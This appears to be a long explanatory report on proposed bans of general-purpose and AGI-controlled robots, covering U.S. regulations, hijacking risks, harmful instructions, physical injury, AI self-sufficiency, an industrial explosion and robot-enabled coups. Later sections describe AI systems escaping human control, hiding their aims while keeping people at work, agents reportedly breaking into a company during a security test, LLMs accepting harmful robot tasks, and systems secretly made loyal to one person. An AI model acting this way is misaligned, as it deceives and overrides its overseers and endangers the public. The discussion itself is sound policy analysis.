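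The exemption makes a good deal of sense for general-purpose robots without AGI. Few people are nearby to get hurt, and sending a separate machine for every repair is expensive. Steering from Earth is also slow. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A controller on Earth that sent fifty movement commands a second, as π0.5 does, would send about 130 before it received any feedback on the first. For Mars, the wait for a reply ranges from about six minutes to more than forty. Robots there need to handle surprises on their own, and general controllers are meant to do that.

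A legislator would still have to decide whether a ban applies to robots whose bodies are on Earth or to those whose controllers are. A ban based only on the body's location would let a company run an AGI in Texas that directs robots on the Moon. If only the controller's location mattered, a company could put the controller on a satellite and have it direct an arm in a Rotterdam warehouse. Distance would not prevent this, since a radio signal takes only a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 550 kilometres overhead. A sensible rule for robots would ban AGI-controlled bodies from operating on Earth wherever their controllers were, and a separate rule would have to cover AGI on Earth that controls bodies elsewhere.

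Another difficulty is that companies will build and test space robots on Earth for the foreseeable future, so they would need an exemption for factories and test sites. Those sites would hold working examples of the machines the ban is supposed to keep out of use. The robots could also return to Earth, as spacecraft already do. Their software could return more easily, since anyone who can receive a radio signal can copy a controller that has learned useful skills on the Moon.

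The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has registered. A government could therefore license general robots in space and require that they never operate on Earth. This would protect reasonably well against hijacking, because a hijacked robot on the Moon can't break into a house on Earth. It would help much less against an AGI that escaped human control, which could do harm through its communications with Earth whatever happened to its robots.

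### The American listing of foreign-made robots

The broadest American restriction on robots comes from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio and telecommunications, and is unrelated to these proposals. On 28 July 2026 the commission added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which bars equipment from receiving new authorization on security grounds. Most electronic devices need this authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, so the listing effectively bans new models.

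According to the FCC's public notice (2026), a group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent its determination to the commission on 27 July, and the law then required the commission to act. The agencies argued that dependence on foreign robots makes American supply chains vulnerable, and warned that hostile actors could use robots' data to spy on Americans or could take over the robots remotely. RAND has a similar worry about remote takeover, but the listing treats it as a problem with foreign production, not with general ability.

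A robot counts as "advanced" if it meets all four of the criteria described in K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026):

- It is a mobile machine, such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot or a warehouse robot, that can move over the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands or sensor data.
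- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and controlling software, which may run remotely.

The exclusions cover connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Some of these have their own rules. Foreign-made drones, for instance, went on the Covered List in December 2025.

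Generality is not one of the criteria. Among robots from abroad, the listing blocks new models of a robot vacuum if it is heavy enough, and of a humanoid that replays one routine if it has a network connection. It does not cover a welding arm or a simple arm directed by a remote general model, because both are fixed in place, even though the arm with the remote model can take on the widest range of tasks of the four. The definition of software mentions the weights of AI models, the numbers that training adjusts, but does not distinguish a model that can recognise a sock from one that can run a household.

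The agencies' determination cites a security flaw found in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and indoor maps from thousands of household robots, so the agencies clearly had such robots in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that the effect on vacuums may have been inadvertent, but Sidley disagrees and has the better evidence.

"Foreign-produced" has an unusual meaning here. A robot escapes the listing only if it is a "domestic end product" under American procurement rules. The maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029. Suppose that a robot contains $10,000 worth of components, $3,000 of them foreign. Its American share is

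($10,000 − $3,000) ÷ $10,000 = 70%,

so it passes in 2028 and fails in 2029 without any change to the machine. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. The country where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software, on the other hand, doesn't matter for this test. That is odd for a rule concerned with remote takeover, since an attacker is more likely to get in through the software than through an imported motor.

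Under the listing, people may keep robots they have already bought, and shops may still import and sell models that the commission approved earlier, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). The listing also does not affect the federal government's own purchases. For approved models, a waiver lets manufacturers issue software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. Without it, the commission's rules would have blocked even security patches. An update that only enabled an old foreign model to do new chores might fall outside the waiver. If so, this apparently unintended restriction would be the closest American law comes to limiting a robot's generality.

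Hardware changes need separate permission. The commission granted the first such waiver for a robot in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

Makers of new foreign robots can ask the Department of War for a "conditional approval", but they must apply by 1 January 2028. They must disclose their ownership and supply chains and submit a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first two approvals came in September, for robotic lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna and warehouse transport robots from the Indian company ANSCER. Both approvals last indefinitely if the companies keep to their plans. A further batch in October included a floor cleaner from Matic Robots (Steptoe, *FCC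 Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals*, 2026). Even makers of highly task-specific robots, such as mowers and floor cleaners, have needed an exemption.

A second measure based on origin may follow. On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which allows him to impose tariffs or quotas. He has not imposed any yet. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that officials must first negotiate with trading partners and report back by about 26 April 2027. Tariffs or quotas could apply to the fixed arms that the FCC's listing does not cover.

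### Bills on government use, schools and weapons

The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would bar federal agencies from buying ground robots made or assembled by companies based in, or controlled by, a "covered nation". An existing statute defines these nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One year after the bill became law, agencies would also have to stop operating such robots, and nobody could use federal grants or contract money to buy or run them.

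The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could claim exemptions in the national interest, such as for research or counter-terrorism. They could also use a robot after modifying it so that it no longer exchanged data with its foreign maker or posed a cybersecurity risk. The bill lists humanoids as an example of ground robots and treats them the same as wheeled patrol robots.

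Elise Stefanik introduced the House version of the American Security Robotics Act in April 2026, a week after Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version. wtfvote.us' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) lists the Senate bill's referral to committee on 26 March as its latest action.

Two other efforts in Congress target Chinese robots. In July the House passed a bill to bar the military from using them, as Chen (2026) reports in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. That month, lawmakers from both parties also pushed for a law to keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). That proposal would restrict robots based on their origin, their shape and where they work.

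New York's bill on humanoids in schools concerns their use. The school district in Salamanca, a small city in western New York, planned to put a humanoid called Sally in a high school classroom in autumn 2026. Sally has silicone skin, long hair, facial expressions and a moving upper body, and was to work alongside an on-screen AI avatar. The state's education commissioner wrote to the district with concerns about the effect on students, and the district put the project on hold.

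Shelley Mayer, who chairs the state senate's education committee, then introduced a bill that would require school districts and charter schools to prohibit AI-enabled humanoids from teaching. Humanoid Guide's *New York bill would ban AI humanoid school robots from teaching* lists tutoring and grading among the forbidden duties. Andrew Kiguel, whose company Realbotix makes Sally, objects that the state would ban the technology before anyone had tried it in a classroom. But Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's sponsors, says that schools should adopt only technology that research supports.

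The senate bill went to the rules committee on 29 July, and a companion bill went to the assembly's education committee on 2 September, as FastDemocracy's *A 11693* (2026) shows. Legislators expect to consider the matter in January 2027. Even if the bill passes, it will not settle much about general robots, because Sally can talk about many subjects but can do very little physically, and the bill, like any ban on humanoids, would not cover versatile robots of other shapes.

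Bills about weapons also restrict how robots are used. A New York bill would stop police from using robots that are armed or could injure people, and from using robots for surveillance. It has been in committee since January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). In 2023, Massachusetts legislators filed a bill, supported by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, to prohibit mounting weapons on robots, with exceptions such as military work. It did not become law in that session. Such a rule would prohibit a bomb-disposal robot with a gun but allow an unarmed AGI-based humanoid.

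None of these American laws and bills prohibits a robot for being general, and neither does any widely known treaty. Some country may have an overlooked ban, but the robotics industry would almost certainly have noticed one in a large market. A legislator who wanted such a ban could draw on existing law, since the FCC can already stop a new type of robot from going on sale, but would have to define generality from scratch.

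## The case from hijacking and physical harm

The agencies behind the FCC's listing feared that someone could take over foreign robots remotely. The same fear is the main security argument against general-purpose robots, wherever companies make them. Vermeer and colleagues develop it in some detail, and it goes roughly like this:

- The harm that a robot can do depends on what its body can do.
- General-purpose robots can do more kinds of things than task-specific ones.
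- Many robots run the same software and take commands from the same servers.
- A single flaw or malicious update could therefore turn a large number of capable machines against the people around them.

The points about what robots can do are hard to dispute, since a hijacker can do less with a robot vacuum than with a humanoid. Companies ordinarily sell connected products that share software, and in early 2026 the owner of a vacuum cleaner showed what that can lead to. But the conclusion is still a scenario, and Vermeer and colleagues report no case of anyone turning a fleet of robots on people.

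A robot can also hurt someone without any attacker. It might misunderstand an instruction, obey one it should have refused, or fall on someone when a part fails. Generality and AGI affect these dangers differently from the way they affect hijacking, so a legislator should consider the two separately.

### One token and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token meant to prove he owned it. As Lichtenberg reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026), the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live camera feeds, switch on microphones and put together floor plans of strangers' homes.

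Azdoufal did not exploit the flaw. He told The Verge, a technology news site, about it, and The Verge contacted DJI. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* quotes DJI as saying it had "resolved" the issue, but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that the fix was not yet complete.

This case is good evidence for the point about shared software. Azdoufal didn't have to break into the other vacuums one by one, because a mistake on the company's servers, which he found by accident, left every connected device open at once. The case is much weaker evidence about physical harm. Nobody attacked anyone, and even an intruder with full control of the wheels could do little worse than trip someone.

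The flaw also had nothing to do with generality, since these were task-specific robots. But the same mistake at a company that makes humanoids could expose thousands of machines with hands. Some humanoids already let a stranger act inside the home. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* describes NEO, a $20,000 household robot from 1X Technologies, as roughly 60–70% autonomous. For the rest, a person in California steers it with a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home. Anyone who stole that person's access could control the robot and see through its cameras.

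One person can steer only about one humanoid at a time, so an attacker with access to 7,000 of them would need thousands of accomplices to use them all at once. A general-purpose controller removes much of this difficulty. An attacker who hijacks a thousand humanoids that can only replay one fixed routine has to write a new controller to use the many other things their bodies can do. If the robots run something like π0.7, the attacker can instruct all of them with the same sentence. Vermeer and colleagues similarly write that attackers may be able to send future robots malicious instructions as well as malicious code.

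Today's general-purpose robots would often fail to carry out such an instruction. If a robot gets each stage of an unfamiliar job right 70% of the time, and the stages are independent, it will complete a five-stage job about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). That is too unreliable for an owner, but an attacker with 7,000 such robots would still get nearly 1,200 successes.

AGI might also make hijacking worse by finding the security flaws, planning the attack and coordinating the robots, which would otherwise take a large and skilled team. However, it could do all of this from the attacker's own computers, so a rule that kept AGI out of robot controllers would not stop it from sending instructions to ordinary general-purpose robots. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot without the onboard computing power to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to an attacker who has such a model.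 That seems right mainly for robots that have lost their network connection, because a connected robot can take instructions from an AGI running elsewhere.

### RAND's table and the attack on the ports

Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats by who is attacking and how much damage the attack does. Every case they imagine involves people, AGI and robots working together.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
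|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Stalking, threats to relatives, extortion | Single or occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, key staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency | General warfare |

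They do not estimate how likely any of these is. The entries under intimidation need few assumptions, since Azdoufal already had the cameras and microphones a stalker would want, without AGI or a general-purpose robot. For assaults, Vermeer and colleagues imagine AGI agents that hijack robots for hire, so that a customer could have someone attacked with less risk of injury or arrest. This would require robots strong and mobile enough to hurt someone, and AI that would carry out the request.

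The entries on the right require much more of an attacker, who would have to control many machines, probably from several manufacturers, and have them in the right places. The attacker would also have to keep control of them until they had done the damage, while the manufacturers and the authorities tried to shut them down.

The most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, self-driving vehicles and drones deliver explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Other self-driving vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. The explosions, fires and chemicals endanger the million people who live or work nearby. The attack also damages a significant part of the country's oil refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping capacity.

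Recovery would be slow, because people would stop trusting robots until someone found out how the attackers got in. If robots had replaced many of the workers who repair infrastructure, there might be too few trained people left to rebuild. This shortage is more likely with general-purpose robots than with drones, since repair work involves a wide range of tasks.

The tanks, the people and the port's share of container traffic are real, but the hijacking, the explosives and the coordination by AGI are hypothetical. Vermeer and colleagues don't explain how the attackers would get the explosives or load them. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect the public. This is less alarming than it looks, because they compare a worldwide count of robots, including self-driving vehicles and drones, with the American federal workforce.

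### Cars, drones and ordinary security

Most of the machines in the ports example are not general-purpose robots. Cars, drones and locomotives are all fairly narrow, and a ban on general-purpose robots would leave them in use. They can also do a lot of damage. A car that weighs 1,500 kilograms and travels at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) has an energy of

½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 joules,

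compared with 0.18 joules for the mopping robot. If governments allow self-driving cars on public roads in spite of this, an opponent of the ban can fairly ask why they should forbid a humanoid that walks slowly and folds laundry.

One reply is that general-purpose robots can go to more places and do more things than cars can. A hijacked car can't climb the stairs of a house or pick up a tool. Vermeer and colleagues compare a compromised robot to an insider, such as a disloyal employee, who is already in the building and expected to be there. Cars are also easier to make safe in some respects. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) points out that roads have traffic laws, signals and a predictable layout, so engineers can anticipate much of what a car will encounter. Kitchens and hospital rooms have nothing equivalent.

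This reply works well for indoor assaults and sabotage but less well for mass-casualty attacks, in which a vehicle's weight and speed would often be more useful to a hijacker than a humanoid's hands. If mass casualties are the main worry, legislators have at least as much reason to secure cars and drones as to ban humanoids.

Another objection is that ordinary security would be enough. Vermeer and colleagues largely agree, at least for most settings. They think that existing good practice for machines that combine software with moving parts could mitigate the risks if companies apply it properly. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, responded to the DJI case with "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that." (The IoT, or internet of things, is the general name for everyday devices with an internet connection.)

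His remark can support either side. DJI's servers failed to check which vacuums a token was for, an elementary flaw that engineers know how to prevent. Shared software also helps defenders, because a company can repair every robot overnight with an update. But if experts have known about these problems for years and companies still sell insecure devices, we have little reason to expect humanoid makers to be much more careful.

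Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety published since 2021 and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to cybersecurity. Lichtenberg notes that, according to the security company Thales, 67% of organisations that had suffered attacks on their cloud systems cited theft of credentials, such as passwords and tokens. Thales sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, and its survey was not about robots. However, robots that depend on a company's servers are exposed to the same kind of theft. AI coding tools probably also make it easier for people without much expertise to find security flaws, though defenders can use them too.

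Better security would make hijacking rarer for every kind of robot, without requiring a definition of generality. The case for a ban depends on the harm robots could do when security fails. One successful attack on a fleet of dexterous humanoids could be much worse than many attacks on vacuum cleaners, so a ban could be justified even if such an attack is unlikely. Nobody has good estimates of the probability or the damage, and the published scenarios don't include any.

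### Harmful and misunderstood instructions

An owner can cause harm just by giving a robot a bad instruction. The best-known test of this is *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, to imagine that they controlled a robot with arms, could talk to people, and would get accurate written descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw. They then gave each chatbot a list of tasks that included ordinary chores, such as making coffee, and 31 harmful ones, such as theft, blackmail and poisoning.

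Each chatbot went through the list twice, once rating only how difficult each task would be and once also saying whether the task was acceptable.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat, running Meta's Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| Google's Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-4 | 1 | 4 |

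Each of the four chatbots accepted at least one harmful task, a result King's College London publicised in *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025). Each also rated as feasible at least one task that Azeem and colleagues consider impossible, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. They concluded that none of the four was safe for general-purpose use on a robot.

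That conclusion rests on a strict standard under which a single failure makes a system unsafe. Azeem and colleagues compare this to the first test flights of an aircraft, where one failure of a critical part is enough to ground it. The standard makes sense for deciding whether a product is ready, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would cause harm. No robot moved in these tests, and each chatbot went through each version of the list only once.

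The table's acceptability ratings are better evidence than its feasibility ratings. Azeem and colleagues treat a rating of "feasible" as a form of approval, which seems too harsh. A locksmith can say that a door would be easy to break into without agreeing to do it.

GPT-4 failed only one task there, and the other three chatbots failed it too. The task was to move a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach, into a corner. The prompt did not say whether the person had agreed, and Azeem and colleagues argue that a robot should refuse unless it has permission. A carer who puts a walking frame away at bedtime makes the same movements as a bully who takes it, so a robot can't tell from the instruction alone whether such an action is safe, and also has to know who is in the room and what they want.

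General-purpose robots are clearly worse in this respect. The mopping robot can't misunderstand a request to move a wheelchair, because it doesn't accept such requests. A robot that accepts any instruction will sooner or later get one that is dangerous, ambiguous or malicious. The models may also be biased against some groups. In a separate test, Azeem and colleagues had the language model Mistral 7B play a security patrol officer who judges how risky people are. It tended to rate Black, Palestinian, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others, as high risk. A real patrol robot that made similar judgements could use them to decide whom to follow or block.

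Safeguards in the model provide only partial protection. Barez reports that he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to behave hazardously despite their safeguards.

AGI might reduce this risk, because a more capable controller may recognise danger that a weaker one misses. A good general model can identify spilled drain cleaner as a danger to a toddler, who might drink it. In the test by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted only one harmful task, while Llama 2 accepted ten. Companies have since replaced all four models tested with much more capable ones, so the counts are weak evidence about the robots of late 2026.

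However, the comparison between GPT-4 and Llama 2 is weak evidence for this optimistic view. The chatbots differed in their safety training as well as their ability, and four products are too few to separate the effects of the two. It is also easier to recognise danger in a written list than to notice it through a camera in time to stop a robot's arm. Barez thinks current models are poor at this kind of physical judgement. Greater ability can also make a robot more obedient, as π0.7 was with the dishes and the rubbish bin.

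An AGI controller would probably misunderstand fewer instructions than a weaker general-purpose controller on the same jobs. But people would give it harder and riskier jobs, including some they would never trust to a robot today, so the total number of accidents could still rise. The AGI's good judgement also can't protect anyone if a hijacker has replaced the controller. These points assume that the AGI is trying to do what people want, and an AGI that acted against human control on its own would be a separate problem.

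### Falls and blows

A robot that loses power or breaks a joint can hurt someone even if nobody has attacked it and it has understood everything correctly. Suppose that a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and that its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres when it falls over. The fall releases

60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules,

or about 2,600 times as much energy as the mopping robot has in a collision. Only part of this would go into a person underneath, but it could easily injure a child.

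This calculation doesn't depend on whether the robot is general or uses AGI. A humanoid that replays one fixed routine falls just as hard as one that does housework on request. If Lightning, the half-marathon winner, also weighs 60 kilograms, it has about 1,500 joules of kinetic energy at its racing speed of 7 metres per second. AGI could make robots safer if it controlled them better and they stumbled less often, but it can't do much about a snapped cable.

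The most specific public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), he also alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 humanoid produced more than double the force needed to break an adult's skull.

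Gruendel also says a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News reports that the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, reports a quarter of an inch. Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

These are one side's claims in a dispute about a dismissal, and they concern test results and a damaged refrigerator, not an injured person. But they are plausible, because a machine that lifts heavy objects at a useful speed needs strong motors, which can also make it hit hard. Figure has changed the design of its next model, Figure 03, which has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that can detect a force equivalent to three grams, as Mondaq notes. Padding and sensors may prevent many injuries, but they need testing at full speed and after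 a fault.

Generality does matter indirectly, because it affects how strong a robot has to be. Engineers can give a task-specific robot just enough strength for its one job, but a general-purpose robot needs enough for the hardest job it will do. A robot that can lift an adult out of bed has the same motors when it hands a child a cup. Software can limit the force it uses, but then safety depends on software that may be faulty or hijacked. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of robots that care for elderly people, which is easier if the robot doesn't also have to move furniture.

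The number of robots matters too. Figure forecasts that it will have more than 200,000 in factories and homes by 2029, according to Thubron. Companies in this industry often miss their forecasts, but if Figure met this one and each robot had a one-in-a-million chance per day of falling on someone, there would be about one such accident every five days. That may be acceptable if the robots prevent more injuries than they cause, for instance by lifting patients so that nurses don't hurt their backs, but it would be less acceptable if most of them were folding laundry.

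## The case from human control, power and work

Better passwords and padded limbs would do little about an AI system that works against people on its own, or about rulers and companies that no longer need anyone's labour. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a safety lab called Convergent Robotics, list several such dangers. Robots could do irreversible harm on a large scale. They could remove the safety devices from their own bodies and, in the extreme case, build more robots. People could rearrange workplaces and homes around machines until they forgot how to manage without them. The owners of a few large fleets could collect most of the profits, and a leader with enough robots could stage a coup. Alt and colleagues describe the list as their current intuitions and propose research on real robots, not a ban.

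Some of these dangers require AGI, some require only capable robot bodies, and some require both. Banning the wrong one could mean giving up a great deal without preventing the harm.

### AI's dependence on people

At present, an AI system couldn't keep running for long without the people who maintain it. It runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity from power plants that people operate and repair. The chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge this requires exists only in engineers' heads. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore probably destroy itself too. If it has long-term goals, it has a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

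General-purpose robots could remove that reason. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. Such a population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, run power plants and repair its own machines.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon this could happen. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because of their controllers, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and joints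 also fall short. He points to the Starship delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. It worked well six years ago, and he wrote then that such robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't.

Even cheap, durable robots would take time to build. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, that production doubles every year and that no robot wears out. The total after n years is

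10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1).

This passes ten million after ten years and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, while Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion. On these assumptions, Cotra's ten-year timeline is just about possible if production starts doubling now and the bodies are good enough. Lee doubts both conditions.

An AI system may not need robot hands, though, if it can get people to act for it by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. AI can also do harm through computers alone. In July 2026, OpenAI found that, during a security test, a swarm of its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

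But people can stop cooperating, which gives them some protection that robots would take away. Lee thinks the society with earpieces would need tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space. AI Impacts argues that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group. An AI system that openly turned on humanity would lose these workers, but it might keep them for years if it hid its aims and paid its bills. Dependence on people is therefore better protection against extermination than against an AI system that gains control and keeps people at work.

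Many narrow machines could also do much of what general-purpose robots would do. Lee says that for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper and tougher, and can do 90% of the job if a person puts the box of parts next to it. Cotra expects the remaining tasks, such as making repairs and handling surprises in mines and power plants, to require general-purpose robots. She seems right, at least for a while. An AI system could design a special machine for every remaining task, but it would then have to build and repair thousands of kinds of machine. Cotra also mentions a route that no robot ban would block, in which AI directs laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

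The best reason to limit general-purpose robots on these grounds may be that people would have a better chance of spotting an AI system that was preparing to survive without them. To be sure of surviving, the system would have to practise making chips and maintaining a power grid. AI Impacts thinks people would notice that much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly predicts that the robots and factories it needed would have to grow to about the size of the world economy and would be difficult to hide. If general-purpose robots already ran most factories and power plants, this practice would look like their normal work.

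This argument depends on combining AGI with general-purpose bodies. A robot with a weak controller won't plot anything, and an AGI with few robots still needs people. But a software update could put an AGI in control of millions of bodies overnight. A legislator who accepts the argument would therefore want to limit the number of general-purpose bodies in service, whatever software they run today.

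### Robots that build robots

If AI could do every worker's job, robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants that robots need. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, called the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". They expected AI to direct human workers at first, and robots to do all the work in factories later.

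The main premise is that a shortage of workers limits production today. A company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it, because workers, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast production could grow without this limit. It uses American government tables for 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what buildings and machines each industry holds. It assumes that AGI can do all the work and that no other technology improves. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

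With only one kind of product, the calculation would be

growth rate = (new equipment made per year − equipment worn out per year) ÷ equipment in use.

Suppose that automated factories have $100 billion worth of equipment, make another $70 billion worth each year and wear out $11 billion worth. Their growth rate is (70 − 11) ÷ 100 = 0.59 per year, so their output doubles in

ln 2 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years.

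The dollar figures are invented, but the real tables give the same growth rate under a plausible set of assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the full calculation and adds the assumptions one at a time, starting with free labour and factories that run around the clock, as in wartime.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
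| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and energy costs more | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes one month to come into use, and buildings take six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If output doubled every 1.2 years, it would double five times in six years and end up 32 times as high. If it doubled every 2.2 years, it would be between six and seven times as high after six years, while an economy growing at 3% a year would gain only about 19%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later allows industries to change their methods and estimates doubling times of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption.

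The first years would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that the whole economy would take several years to double its production after AGI arrived. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

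All of this depends on full automation, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes may not happen. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that simple hardware would be enough. He points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is a good reply to Brooks's argument that robots need humanlike touch, though most people with a hook also have a hand. Lee's worry about durability remains unanswered. If a motor in a robot's elbow fails every week and each repair costs $6,000, repairs alone cost about $36 per hour of round-the-clock work, which is more than the worker would have cost.

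Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because people whose jobs had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. That would be true if workers could move freely, but Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the 1% of the work that a robot can't do. An unemployed accountant in Ohio couldn't easily fill that job. The calculation is good evidence that shortages of metal or machinery wouldn't prevent very fast growth after full automation, but not that full automation is near.

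Binder thinks fast growth could eventually give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. The danger is that people might not be able to control it. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much, including weapons. Alt and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to steer such growth towards what people need.

The argument supports a ban on AGI much more strongly than a ban on general-purpose bodies. Binder describes a workforce of factory arms, self-driving excavators, cranes and arms on wheels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes humanoids to simplify its calculations and says they are probably not the most efficient choice. A self-driving excavator would not be a general-purpose robot even under AGI control. If legislators banned general-purpose bodies and left AGI legal, companies would lose a convenient machine for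 odd jobs but could still automate most of heavy industry. They could also move to a country without the ban.

### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Robot soldiers might lack this reluctance, and their makers could train them to obey one person. A coup wouldn't require automating the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

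A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that a coup requires 1,000 people to know about it in advance, and that each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. With only five people it is 0.99⁵ ≈ 95%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs thousands of people is clearly harder to keep secret than one that needs a handful of people and a fleet of robots.

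Forethought describes four ways in which someone could get such a fleet:

- The army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.
- An executive at an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to him or her, and they pass that loyalty on to the military systems they later help to build.
- A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else takes over the army's robots.
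- A group uses AI to develop and build weapons of its own in secret.

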